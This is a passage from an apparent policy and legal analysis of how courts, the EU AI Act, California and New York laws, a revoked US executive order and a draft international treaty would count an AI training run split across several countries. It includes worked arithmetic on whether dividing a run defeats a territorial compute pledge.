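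In Britain, the Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Menashe Business Mercantile Ltd. & Anor v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2002). Menashe's patent covered a casino system made up of a host computer, players' terminals and the communication between them. The bookmaker William Hill supplied British gamblers with a program, usually on a CD, that turned their computers into terminals. Its host computer was in Antigua or Curaçao. William Hill argued that nobody put the invention into effect in the United Kingdom, because the host computer, an essential part of it, was in the Caribbean. Its lawyer accepted that, on this argument, nobody would be infringing the patent in any country.

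Menashe's lawyer had illustrated the gap with a telecommunications device that straddles the border between France and Germany, with an essential part on each side. If infringement required both parts to be in one country, the device's owner could use it freely. The lower court judge thought this monstrous and ruled that it was enough for the invention to have an effect in the United Kingdom. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but not the reason. Lord Justice Aldous pointed out that effects could be economic, physical or perhaps even emotional, while the statute concerned putting the invention to use. He asked instead who used the system and where. He concluded that the gambler used it at a terminal in Britain, and in a real sense used the host computer there too, although it operated in Antigua. Aldous added that it would make no difference if the host were on a satellite or on a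 border between two countries.

He did not claim that the computer itself was in Britain. The law concerned the use of the computer, which took place somewhere other than where the machine was. In the sample run, the developer's staff are in E and, like the gambler, they send instructions to distant computers and wait for the output. On this reasoning, their use of the data centers takes place in E, even though the chips are in A, B and C.

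That is some support for the direction test, but treaty drafters should be careful about borrowing from patent law. Patent law protects an inventor's market, which is where the customers are. A pledge on very large training runs is meant to prevent a dangerous model from being built, and the states with the chips are best placed to do that.

### Where Stable Diffusion was trained

The training of an AI model came before the English High Court in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The picture agency Getty Images alleged that Stability AI, an English company, had copied millions of its photographs from the web to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The first version of the model grew out of research at a university in Munich, and Stability gave two of the researchers access over the internet to a cluster of chips that it rented from Amazon. The cluster was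 outside the United Kingdom, according to the law firm William Fry's page *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The company, some of the researchers and the chips were therefore connected with different countries, as in the sample run but on a smaller scale.

Copyright is territorial, so Getty had to show that copying took place in Britain. It abandoned this part of its claim shortly before closing submissions and acknowledged that there was no evidence of training or development there. Stability's incorporation in England was not enough to sustain the claim. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had some reason to bring it, because several of Stability's employees or contractors worked in Britain. But the way Stability had trained the model, along with its limited records, made it hard to reconstruct what had happened where. Getty also failed to follow up on some of the documents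 Stability disclosed, and Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on cloud servers abroad. Getty has brought a separate action in the United States, where most of the work was done.

Both sides in effect looked for the place where the computers did the copying, which would correspond to A, B and C in the sample run. This is weak authority for a general rule because the judge did not have to decide the point once Getty had withdrawn the claim. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that the legality of training on protected works will stay open in Britain until a court hears a case in which the training demonstrably took place there, or until Parliament acts. The case shows more clearly that any test based on where the computation happened will depend on the developer keeping good records. Getty had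 access to Stability's documents and could question its witnesses during a trial with twelve days of hearings, but it still struggled to trace the training of a model that was tiny compared with the sample run.

Getty tried to avoid the question of location with its remaining copyright claim. British law also restricts the import and sale of an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because producing its weights in Britain would have been unlawful. This test treats the whole run as if it had taken place in Britain, so it makes no difference how many countries actually hosted it. A state could apply a compute threshold in the same way, by refusing to admit a model whose training it would have forbidden at home. That would regulate the model's sale but could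 not prevent its training.

The High Court rejected Getty's argument. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, quotes the judge's view that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns whether an "infringing copy" must actually have been a copy of something, so it is unlikely to settle where training takes place.

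### Whether territory gives an answer

One could conclude that territorial tests cannot settle where a divided run takes place. Synchronization mixes the sites' work so thoroughly that no part of the finished model comes from a single country. The tests contradict one another, and a developer can easily change the outcome of several. Even Aldous wrote that it would be wrong to apply old ideas of location to a system like William Hill's.

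The other view, which seems closer to the truth, is that territory gives several answers and states can choose among them by treaty. Every chip, coordinator and engineer in the sample run has an address. The tests give different results because they locate different things: the computation, the merging, the finished product and the decisions. Aldous was able to place the use of the casino system in a country by asking where the gambler was instead of where the machine was. The collision rule shows that states can replace a court's answer when they dislike it. The Permanent Court of International Justice remarked that states had long been preparing conventions to remove conflicts between their rules on jurisdiction.

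The sceptics are still right about a pledge that does not specify a test. The judges in *NTP* and *Menashe* could decide those cases because a statute named an act, such as using an invention, and had a recognizable purpose. A pledge of "no training run on our territory" names only a training run, which can be in several places at once. State A could also quote the *Lotus* judgment's statement that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed", and argue that any doubt about its pledge should be resolved in its favor. That passage concerned limits that no treaty had spelled out, so it is weaker support for a state that has signed a restriction. But it suggests that a gap in the text would help whichever state preferred a narrow reading.

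Agreement on a test would depend as much on bargaining as on logic. States with many data centers and few developers would gain from the direction test, because the runs they host would count against other states. States with large developers and little electricity would prefer a test based on where the chips are. The coordinator test might appeal to both groups because a developer could move its coordinator to a third country, which is also a good reason to distrust the test.

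### Jurisdiction over a run and attribution in a tally

States can use different tests for different purposes. Several states can have jurisdiction over the same run, but they cannot each count the whole run in national figures that will be added together.

For jurisdiction, overlap is often useful. State A can switch off the chips in its territory, while State E can order the developer's managers to stop the run and punish them if they refuse. Each state acts within its own borders, as the *Lotus* judgment requires. The any-part test suits jurisdiction well if it includes the state from which the run is directed. A developer might receive contradictory orders or be punished twice for the same conduct, but states can handle such conflicts by consulting one another and agreeing on which of them acts first. A gap in jurisdiction is worse than an overlap because it leaves no state with the power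 to act.

A tally has to count everything exactly once. Suppose an international register adds up the training that each state reports. If A, B, C and D all report the entire sample run because some part of it happened there, the register will show four runs totaling 16×10^26 FLOP instead of one run of 4×10^26. The largest-share, coordinator and direction tests avoid this error by assigning the run to one state, but they can produce odd entries. Under the direction test, E would report 4×10^26 FLOP without having hosted any chips. National shares also add up correctly, since 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0 make 4.0, and they match what happened in each country. But on their own they don't show that the three entries belong to one very large run.

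The objection about double counting therefore applies only to promises that involve adding up compute across states. If a treaty allowed each state a yearly quota of training compute, charging the whole sample run to each of A, B and C would use up three times as much quota as the run needed. The invented pledge, to permit no run of 2×10^26 FLOP or more, requires no such addition. If A, B and C all treated the sample run as forbidden on their territory, the developer would receive three refusals for one run, but no total would be wrong.

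## What existing and proposed AI rules count

Most AI rules with compute thresholds do not depend on where a training run took place. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York imposed duties on companies and counted all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips were. A US executive order, since revoked, also required reports on individual data centers, and a draft treaty would restrict both training runs and the chips that perform them. The sample run of 4×10^26 FLOP shows how these rules differ.

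### What the EU adds up

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider, usually the developer, then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. The Act sets no upper limit on the size of a training run.

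The sample run is 40 times the threshold. The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model, so the countries' shares are added together. Even if they counted separately, the developer would gain nothing, because C's quarter alone would be ten times the threshold. The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with no condition about where the chips are.

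| Computation | Counts toward the 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training separate models whose weights the developer later merges or averages | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights serve as the starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
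| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The developer could not lower its compute total by describing the replicas in A, B and C as three separate models and averaging them once, at the end of training. Under the rule on merged weights, it would still have to add up the compute of all three. The same is true if the sites worked one after another, each starting from the previous site's checkpoint, because the compute used to produce the starting weights counts too.

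The rule on synthetic data appears to cover sites that only generate answers for reinforcement learning, as outside contributors did for INTELLECT-2. If such a site generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines have no specific rule for evaluating the answers with a reference model, though the general rule seems broad enough to cover it.

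It is less clear whether updates that a coordinator rejects count. Discarded synthetic data counts because the developer had to generate it to choose the best samples, but a rejected update may contribute nothing to the model. This makes no difference for the sample run, since the developer would have to discard more than 97% of the work to get below the threshold.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, leaves a gap in the rules. The developer could complete the sample run, never offer the resulting model in Europe, and sell a distilled model there with a much lower compute total. That total would have to include the compute used to generate any private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The gap would exist even if all the chips were in one building.

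A provider may estimate the total from the model's design, using the 6ND rule, or from its hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilization

The hardware formula suits a divided run because the developer can apply it to each site and add the results. If the chips peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at 50% utilization for 100 days, A's share takes about 37,400 chips, B's 32,800 and C's 23,400.

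The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size hardly matters for a run 40 times the threshold, but it could hide a breach of a territorial pledge. State A's reported share of 1.6×10^26 FLOP could be as high as 2.08×10^26, which is above the limit in the hypothetical pledge.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces these duties and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Its power to fine providers took effect on August 2, 2026.

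### The European market as the connection

The developer in E takes on these duties when it places the model on the EU market, whether or not it has an office there. It can do so by selling access through an online interface, uploading the weights for download, or building the model into an app. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing the model on the market, such as running it in a process that is essential to providing a service to third parties.

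If A, B and C are all outside the EU and the developer sells access to customers in Germany, the developer has all the duties of a provider and must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there. If A, B and C are instead EU members and the developer offers and uses the model only elsewhere, it would not have a provider's duties, even though every replica was trained inside the EU. The Act is therefore a poor template for a state that wants to control what happens in its own data centers.

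The market test can still take effect before training is complete. A provider must estimate the total compute before it starts a large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A developer that planned to sell the model in Europe might therefore have to report the sample run before the chips in A, B and C started running. The developer's security duties can also extend to the physical infrastructure behind the model, so they could apply to data centers that European inspectors have no right to enter.

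The developer can also stay out of the European market. If it clearly prohibits use of the model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the provider.

Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under Recital 106 of the Act this duty likewise applies wherever the copying for training took place. Stability AI benefited from having trained Stable Diffusion outside Britain, but a provider on the EU market would still need a copyright policy if it trained its model abroad. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so it is uncertain how far a court would apply EU copyright law to copying in another country.

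Decentralized runs also make it harder to identify the provider, because dozens of people may supply the chips. According to the Commission, the provider is usually the group's coordinator (the organization in charge, not the machine that merges updates), though it may be the group as a whole. Prime Intellect would probably be the provider of INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI of Covenant-72B. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a language model is general-purpose. Counting every participant's work, INTELLECT-1 used 6×10^22 FLOP, which is below that level, and Covenant-72B used 4.8×10^23, which is above it.

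A change of company can matter more than a change of country. If the same developer continues training a model at a new site, the Commission regards it as the same model. If an independent company continues the training, that company normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose the developer used 3×10^26 FLOP in A and B, and another company then used 1×10^26 in C. That is exactly a third, so the second company would not meet the criterion.

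### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The definition does not depend on where the chips are, so the whole sample run counts, and its total is four times the threshold. If California counted each site separately, A and B would still exceed the threshold, but C, at exactly 10^26, would not.

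SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new model when they release it and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Like the EU's rules, these duties do not prevent anyone from training a large model.

The statute defines a frontier developer by what it has trained or started to train, without requiring an office, data center or customer in California. California would still need a lawful basis for applying the statute to a company in state E, most obviously that the company does business in California. This issue may not arise often, because many leading developers have their headquarters in California. For those companies, California is in the position of state E and can regulate them even if every chip is abroad.

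New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers, including a written safety plan and prompt reports of safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state. This resembles the any-part test, except that using the model in the state counts as well as developing it there. If New York were state C, hosting a quarter of the run would probably bring the model under the Act, and so would offering the model to New Yorkers, even if the state hosted none of the training. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

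### Executive Order 14110 and the single data center

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created two reporting duties that would have treated the sample run in opposite ways. One applied to companies developing powerful models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The other applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the cluster rule as covering clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. Under the order, the rule applied only if the machines were also "physically co-located in a single datacenter".

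The threshold for clusters was high. Finishing the sample run in 90 days would take about 103,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, if they worked at about half that speed. In one building, they would just exceed the cluster threshold:

| Location | Chips | Peak operations a second | Reportable cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | 103,000 | 1.02×10^20 | Yes |
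| A | 41,000 | 4.1×10^19 | No |
| B | 36,000 | 3.6×10^19 | No |
| C | 26,000 | 2.5×10^19 | No |

A faster link between the sites would not have changed this result, because the machines would still have been in separate data centers. Even three sites in neighboring American towns could have trained one model together without meeting the definition of a cluster.

The duty on model developers would still have covered the run. Its threshold applied to the total compute used to train the model, no matter how many buildings contributed, and 4×10^26 operations is four times the threshold. The US government could therefore have learned about the run from a developer subject to American law, but not from a register of clusters. If the United States were state A and the developer a foreign company, the duty would have been harder to enforce. The order's requirement that American cloud companies verify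 the identity of foreign customers might then have helped the government learn who was renting the chips, but not the size of the whole run.

The cluster definition made some sense in 2023, when a single data center was easy to identify and most low-communication methods were still experimental. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the definition did not have to account for later changes. The order's two duties are still a useful comparison for anyone drafting a territorial pledge, because adding up a model's compute covers a training run divided among data centers, which measuring each data center separately can miss.

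### A draft treaty that limits both runs and chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans. They consider such AI a threat to human survival, but concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They describe its numerical limits as best guesses.

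Under the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval in advance, and runs above 10^24 are forbidden. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23. An international technical body can grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The sample run, at 400 times the main limit, would be illegal without an exception. The developer would need 400 states, about twice as many as exist, to reduce each national share to 10^24 FLOP.

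The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, without reference to place. A replica that trains alone between exchanges also fits this definition, so a state could claim that each replica's work is a separate run. If a run of 2.4×10^24 FLOP were split evenly among three states, the whole would exceed the ban's threshold, but each part, at 8×10^23, would not. The articles contain no express rule for adding the parts together. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds in terms of the total operations used to train an AI, which supports counting the whole, but a binding treaty should include that rule in its text.

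The draft and the EU guidelines can also produce different totals for the same calculations. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses. Scher and colleagues would convert operations to a 16-bit equivalent and use the higher of that figure and the actual number. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a 32-bit operation counts twice and an 8-bit operation still counts once.

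Every party would promise not to conduct a forbidden run and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. E would clearly have to stop the developer. In A, B and C, the owner of a data center might argue that it only rents out chips and that its customer conducts the training. That argument would probably fail, because Article I requires each party to prevent development toward superintelligence within its borders as well as its jurisdiction. The draft presumes that any unauthorized run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

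No article deals separately with a party's nationals abroad. If the developer's engineers left E and carried out the run from a state outside the treaty, E's duty would depend on whether its "jurisdiction" included its nationals abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for several other provisions, is clearer on this point because it requires states to extend their criminal laws to prohibited acts by their nationals anywhere.

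In Article VIII, which restricts AI research, Scher and colleagues did consider work divided among three countries, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article forbids states to assist prohibited research, including by hosting it or supplying chips, so each state is responsible for what happens in its territory. A similar clause in Article IV, which covers training runs, would settle the responsibilities of A, B, C and E more directly. Article VIII would also restrict research on distributed training methods that could allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. This might include further work on methods like DiLoCo.

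### Small clusters that work together

The draft also regulates chips. Each party has 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" on its territory into a declared facility and submit a register of the clusters' locations, chips and network connections, which it must update at least every 90 days. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The sites in A, B and C are thousands of times larger than this threshold. D might have nothing to register, because a coordinator can run on ordinary processors.

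Chips in different places count as part of the same cluster if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the machines are "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. Executive Order 14110 had no equivalent provision for distant sites.

This broader definition matters most for small sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Eight groups of that size training one model would take only about three months. No group exceeds the size limit alone, but under the draft they form one cluster of 128 chips.

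The memory limit is another obstacle to low-communication training, because each site must hold a full replica of the model. Sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a replica of about 107 billion parameters at 12 bytes each. A replica in the sample run needs 24 terabytes, almost 19 times the limit.

The approval procedure for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is less well suited to training at several sites. It requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at "the training facility", which implies a single site. If a run used facilities in three states, inspectors would presumably have to visit all of them, and each state might have to report the same run. Duplicate reports would do little harm because they all go to one technical body, which could match them if each report identified the run.

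### How location affects each rule

A developer could avoid the old American cluster duty by spreading its chips among several buildings. Moving chips would not change the total compute counted under the EU Act or SB 53, though the developer could avoid its EU duties by staying out of the European market. Under the draft treaty, moving part of the run from one member state to another would change which government has to act, but the run would still be illegal. If the developer moved C's share to a state outside the treaty, A and B would still have to refuse their parts, provided they counted the whole run.

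These results depend on governments knowing a run's total compute. Ansari observes that the compute rules in the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own figures, and that neither has set up an independent way to check whether someone has avoided a threshold by distributing training. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies that each see only part of it. This can hide the run from governments, but it does not reduce the compute that counts under the EU Act or SB 53.

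Like the draft treaty, the hypothetical pledge limits a training run. But a state could count only the part of the run inside its border, much as the US rule on computing clusters counted only the chips in one building.

| Rule | What it counts or covers | Are sites added together? | Does location matter? | Result for the sample run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's cumulative training compute | Yes | The place of training does not; the EU market does | Duties for the developer if it places the model on the EU market |
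| SB 53 | A model's training compute, including later stages | Yes | The place of training does not; the developer needs some connection with California | Duties for the developer if California law applies to it |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Large developers' frontier models | Yes | Yes, through development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York | Duties for the developer if the model has such a connection |
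| Executive Order 14110, model duty (revoked) | A model's training compute | Yes | The place of training did not; the developer had to be subject to US law | Reportable by such a developer |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster duty (revoked) | The capacity of one data center | No | Yes | No reportable cluster in A, B or C |
| Draft treaty, training limits | A training run | Yes, according to the commentary | Yes, through each party's borders and jurisdiction | Forbidden |
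| Draft treaty, chip register | AI chips in one place or working together | Yes, if networked | Yes | Sites in A, B and C registered and monitored |

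## Whether dividing a run among countries defeats a territorial pledge

The invented pledge forbids any training run of 2×10^26 FLOP or more on a state's territory. Suppose that states A, B and C all adopt it, but each counts only the computation inside its own borders, much as the American cluster rule counted only the chips in one building. The sample run is twice the size that the pledge forbids, and the three states can host it anyway. The argument that territorial pledges are useless generalizes from this example. It has five premises:

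1. Each state counts only its national share of a run.
2. A developer can divide a large run so that every national share stays under the limit.
3. Dividing the run costs the developer less than obeying the limit.
4. No other rule adds the shares together and forbids the whole.
5. The states involved have enough chips and electricity.

If all five hold, a developer can train a model of a size that every state involved promised to prevent, without any state breaking its promise.

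The argument holds even if a developer divides a run openly, because it can send A, B and C the full table of shares and still go ahead. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses "compute structuring" for splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation, and compares it to breaking a large payment into small ones so that no bank has to report it. The concept includes disguising AI training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Disguise is a different problem from open division because it deceives the state, and almost any rule can fail against deception.

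Open division avoids the pledge whether a company spreads a run over three countries to escape a limit or because none of them can supply enough power. American law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them, even if the money was legally obtained. No comparable law appears to cover training runs, so whether open division is lawful depends on how each state counts a divided run.

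### The threshold arithmetic

The pledge also forbids a run of exactly 2×10^26 FLOP, so the number of states a developer needs is the run's total divided by that limit, rounded down, plus one. For the sample run, the division gives 2, so the developer needs three states.

| Division of the sample run | National shares, in units of 10^26 FLOP | Every share under the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35% and 25% | 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0 | Yes |
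| Two equal parts | 2.0 each | No |
| Three equal parts | 1.33 each | Yes |
| Three equal parts, with 10% of the work lost | 1.48 each | Yes |

The last row allows for the inefficiency of training at several sites. If 10% of the computation is wasted, the developer needs 4×10^26 ÷ 0.9 = 4.44×10^26 FLOP for the same result, or 1.48×10^26 in each of three states. Even if the true shares were 30% higher than the developer estimated, each would be 1.92×10^26, still under the limit. Three states can host just under 6×10^26 FLOP between them without reaching the limit, so equal division keeps each state below it as long as less than a third of the computation is wasted. The original split leaves less room for waste, because A's 40% share would reach the limit once a fifth of the computation was wasted.

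No two of the three states can host the run without the third, so A, B and C each have a veto if no fourth state is willing to step in. But the third state's part can be very small. A and B could perform 1.99×10^26 FLOP each and leave C with 2×10^24, which about 500 chips could complete in 90 days at the speed assumed for the sample run. A government that agreed to host those 500 chips might not think of itself as taking part in a very large run.

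A single run split among five states with this limit could use almost 10^27 FLOP, about five times the amount each state promised to prevent. If splitting the run wasted 10% of that compute, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained with 9×10^26 FLOP in one place.

The same arithmetic limits the argument, because larger runs must be divided among more countries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies to help regulate AI, considers a developer that splits a run among several of them. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if a threshold lies just above current models, the developer would need more than ten companies with enough chips. The calculation also applies to countries. A run ten times the size of the sample run would need 21 countries even without losses, and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design,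 at 5×10^28 FLOP, would need 251, more than exist. A fixed limit therefore becomes harder to avoid as runs grow, although a government that kept raising its limit to match the frontier would lose this advantage.

### Whether a state counts only its own share

The argument fails if A, B and C read "training run" as the whole computation. The sample run is then a single run of 4×10^26 FLOP that takes place partly in each state, so all three have to refuse their part, regardless of the chips, the network or the cost.

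State A could still defend the narrower reading. Its inspectors can check the site in A, but they have to rely on the developer or another government for information about what happens in B and C. A might not want to turn away an apparently lawful data center customer based on information its inspectors can't check. It would also have a commercial motive, since the narrower reading lets its data centers accept part of almost any run.

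The wider reading nevertheless fits the pledge better. The danger, if there is one, comes from the finished model, and a model trained in three places is as capable as one trained in a single place with the same effective compute. A government that took the danger seriously would seem to have little reason to promise to prevent runs of a certain size and still help host a larger one. But the pledge's one sentence also allows the narrower reading, and a government under pressure from its data center industry might adopt it. The avoidance argument is therefore a good objection to a pledge that is based on national shares or doesn't specify what is counted, but not to every territorial pledge.

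### Dividing in parallel, in sequence and by stage

A developer can divide a run in three ways, and they depend on quite different technology.

In parallel division, the sites in A, B and C train replicas at the same time and synchronize them. All the evidence about Gemini, DiLoCo and Covenant-72B concerns this kind of division. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods have made parallel division a much more feasible way to avoid thresholds, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Anyone who doubts that these methods work for frontier models has reason to doubt that A, B and C could host the sample run in parallel over ordinary links.

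Division in sequence avoids this doubt. The site in A does the first 40% of the training and saves a checkpoint. The site in B continues from that checkpoint, and the site in C finishes the run. Only one site works on the model at a time, so nothing has to be synchronized across a border, and the training is mathematically the same as in one data center. For the sample run, the weights and the optimizer's values come to 24 terabytes, which a link of 25 gigabits a second can carry in a little over two hours. The developer has to make this transfer only twice. Seferis and Fist consider sequential division the most straightforward kind of compute structuring, because it changes only the logistics and leaves the job almost the same.

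The disadvantage is time. Suppose the sites have 41,000, 36,000 and 26,000 chips, which is enough to complete the run in 90 days if they all work at once. In sequence, each site would take about 90 days to do its own share, and the whole run would take 270. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

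If a training run lasts too long, a competitor that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman assumes that each year chips deliver 1.37 times as much computation per dollar, training methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending grows 3.5-fold. As continuous yearly rates (the natural logarithms of these numbers), these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. The longest useful run is one divided by their sum, which is about 0.375 years, or four and a half months. A 270-day run is about twice that long.

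A developer with about 103,000 chips in each country would not have this problem. It would finish A's share in 36 days, B's in about 32 and C's in about 23, and each site could train other models for the rest of the time. Sequential division therefore suits a company that already has very large data centers in several countries. It would also suit smaller sites if the whole field slowed down. For a world under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes much lower growth rates and gets a limit of 740 days, well above the length of a 270-day run.

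Division by stage puts pre-training in one state and later training in others. It does not work for every run. If the sample run consisted almost entirely of pre-training, whichever state hosted that stage would far exceed the limit. But suppose that pre-training takes 1.8×10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning 2.2×10^26. The second stage is still too large for one state. By the count of 10 operations per parameter and token, however, the weight updates make up six tenths of it, and writing and evaluating the answers make up the other four tenths. The developer could then divide the run like this:

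| State | Work | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training | 1.8×10^26 |
| B | Weight updates in reinforcement learning | 1.32×10^26 |
| C | Writing and evaluating answers | 0.88×10^26 |

The total is again 4×10^26. A sends one checkpoint to B, and B occasionally sends new weights to C, but no two states have to synchronize replicas. This kind of division becomes easier as more of a run shifts from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

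Dividing training into stages also raises the question of which work counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether the American reporting rule of 2023 included fine-tuning. A developer could have trained a model to just under the threshold and then improved it with extensive fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, since it measurably improved a language model's performance at about that level. If state A exempted fine-tuning up to 15%, it could host 1.8×10^26 FLOP of pre-training and another 0.27×10^26 of fine-tuning, and only the pre-training would count. The actual total of 2.07×10^26 would exceed the limit, even though the developer had used only one country.

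A developer can divide a large run among countries even if low-communication training never works at this scale, because sequential division needs only large sites and the ability to copy files. Parallel division at the frontier is plausible but untested across borders, and division by stage depends on the relative sizes of the run's stages.

### Limits per run, per year and per site

A state could apply the limit of 2×10^26 FLOP to each developer's total training in the country during a calendar year, or to the part of a run performed at any one site, rather than to the country's share of a run.

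| What the state limits | Parallel division | Sequential division | Division by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of each run | Three states are enough | Three states are enough, but returning to a state adds to its share | Three states are enough if the work in each stays under the limit |
| Each developer's training per calendar year | Three states are enough, or two if the run continues into a new year | Two states are enough if the developer waits for January | Two states can be enough if the stages fall in different years |
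| Each site's part of a run | One state with three sites is enough | One state with three sites is enough | One state with three sites can be enough |

A yearly limit has an advantage over a limit per run because nobody has to decide where one run ends and the next begins. If a developer stopped at a checkpoint in A, waited a month and called the continuation a new project, A would still count both parts toward the yearly limit. The sample run would also use 80% of the developer's yearly allowance in A, whereas a limit per run would let A host 1.6×10^26 FLOP of a different run every few months.

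The weakness of a yearly limit is that a run can span two years. State A could permit 1.99×10^26 FLOP in the last months of one year and the same amount from January, and so host almost the whole sample run by itself. A yearly limit also restricts developers that train many small models and never come close to training a dangerous one.

Limits per site are the easiest to avoid, because the developer does not need to cross a border. Three data centers in the same country can share the run in parallel or pass a checkpoint from one to the next. A limit on a site's capacity, such as the 10^20 operations a second in the old American cluster rule, slows each site down but does not restrict how much computation the site can contribute given enough time.

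The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a lower compute limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. A territorial pledge could similarly forbid reinforcement learning that uses 2×10^25 FLOP or more. If states counted only national shares, the developer in the example above would then have to spread 2.2×10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning across 12 states. That would be a serious nuisance, but still possible in principle.

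### Whether dividing is worth the cost

Sceptics can point out that developers act as if dividing a run has significant drawbacks. Transformer, which interviewed Erdil about the delays over long connections, infers from the companies' push for giant data centers that the loss of efficiency must be substantial. Even Epoch AI, though much more optimistic about the technology, expects developers to prefer a single campus, citing a Wyoming site that the data center company Crusoe designed to grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts. Building in several countries also means dealing with different regulators and finding skilled workers in each country.

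This is good evidence about what developers choose when they are free to choose. But a developer facing a pledge can no longer put the whole run on a single campus in A, B or C. It can train a smaller model, move the entire run to a state that has made no pledge, or divide the run.

The direct cost of dividing a run looks modest. At the assumed speed, the sample run takes about 222 million chip-hours, and a 10% loss from dividing it adds about 25 million. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay about $50 million on top of $444 million. Sequential division would avoid most of this loss. Fiber would also add little, since Epoch AI's far more demanding network added less than 1% to the cost of the buildings.

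The developer might gain little by dividing the run. If it obeyed the limit, it could still train a model with almost 2×10^26 FLOP, only a factor of two less. *Governing Through the Cloud* observes that a clear improvement usually takes about ten times as much compute. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as Rahman assumes, the developer could also make up the factor of two by waiting less than eight months, without exceeding the limit.

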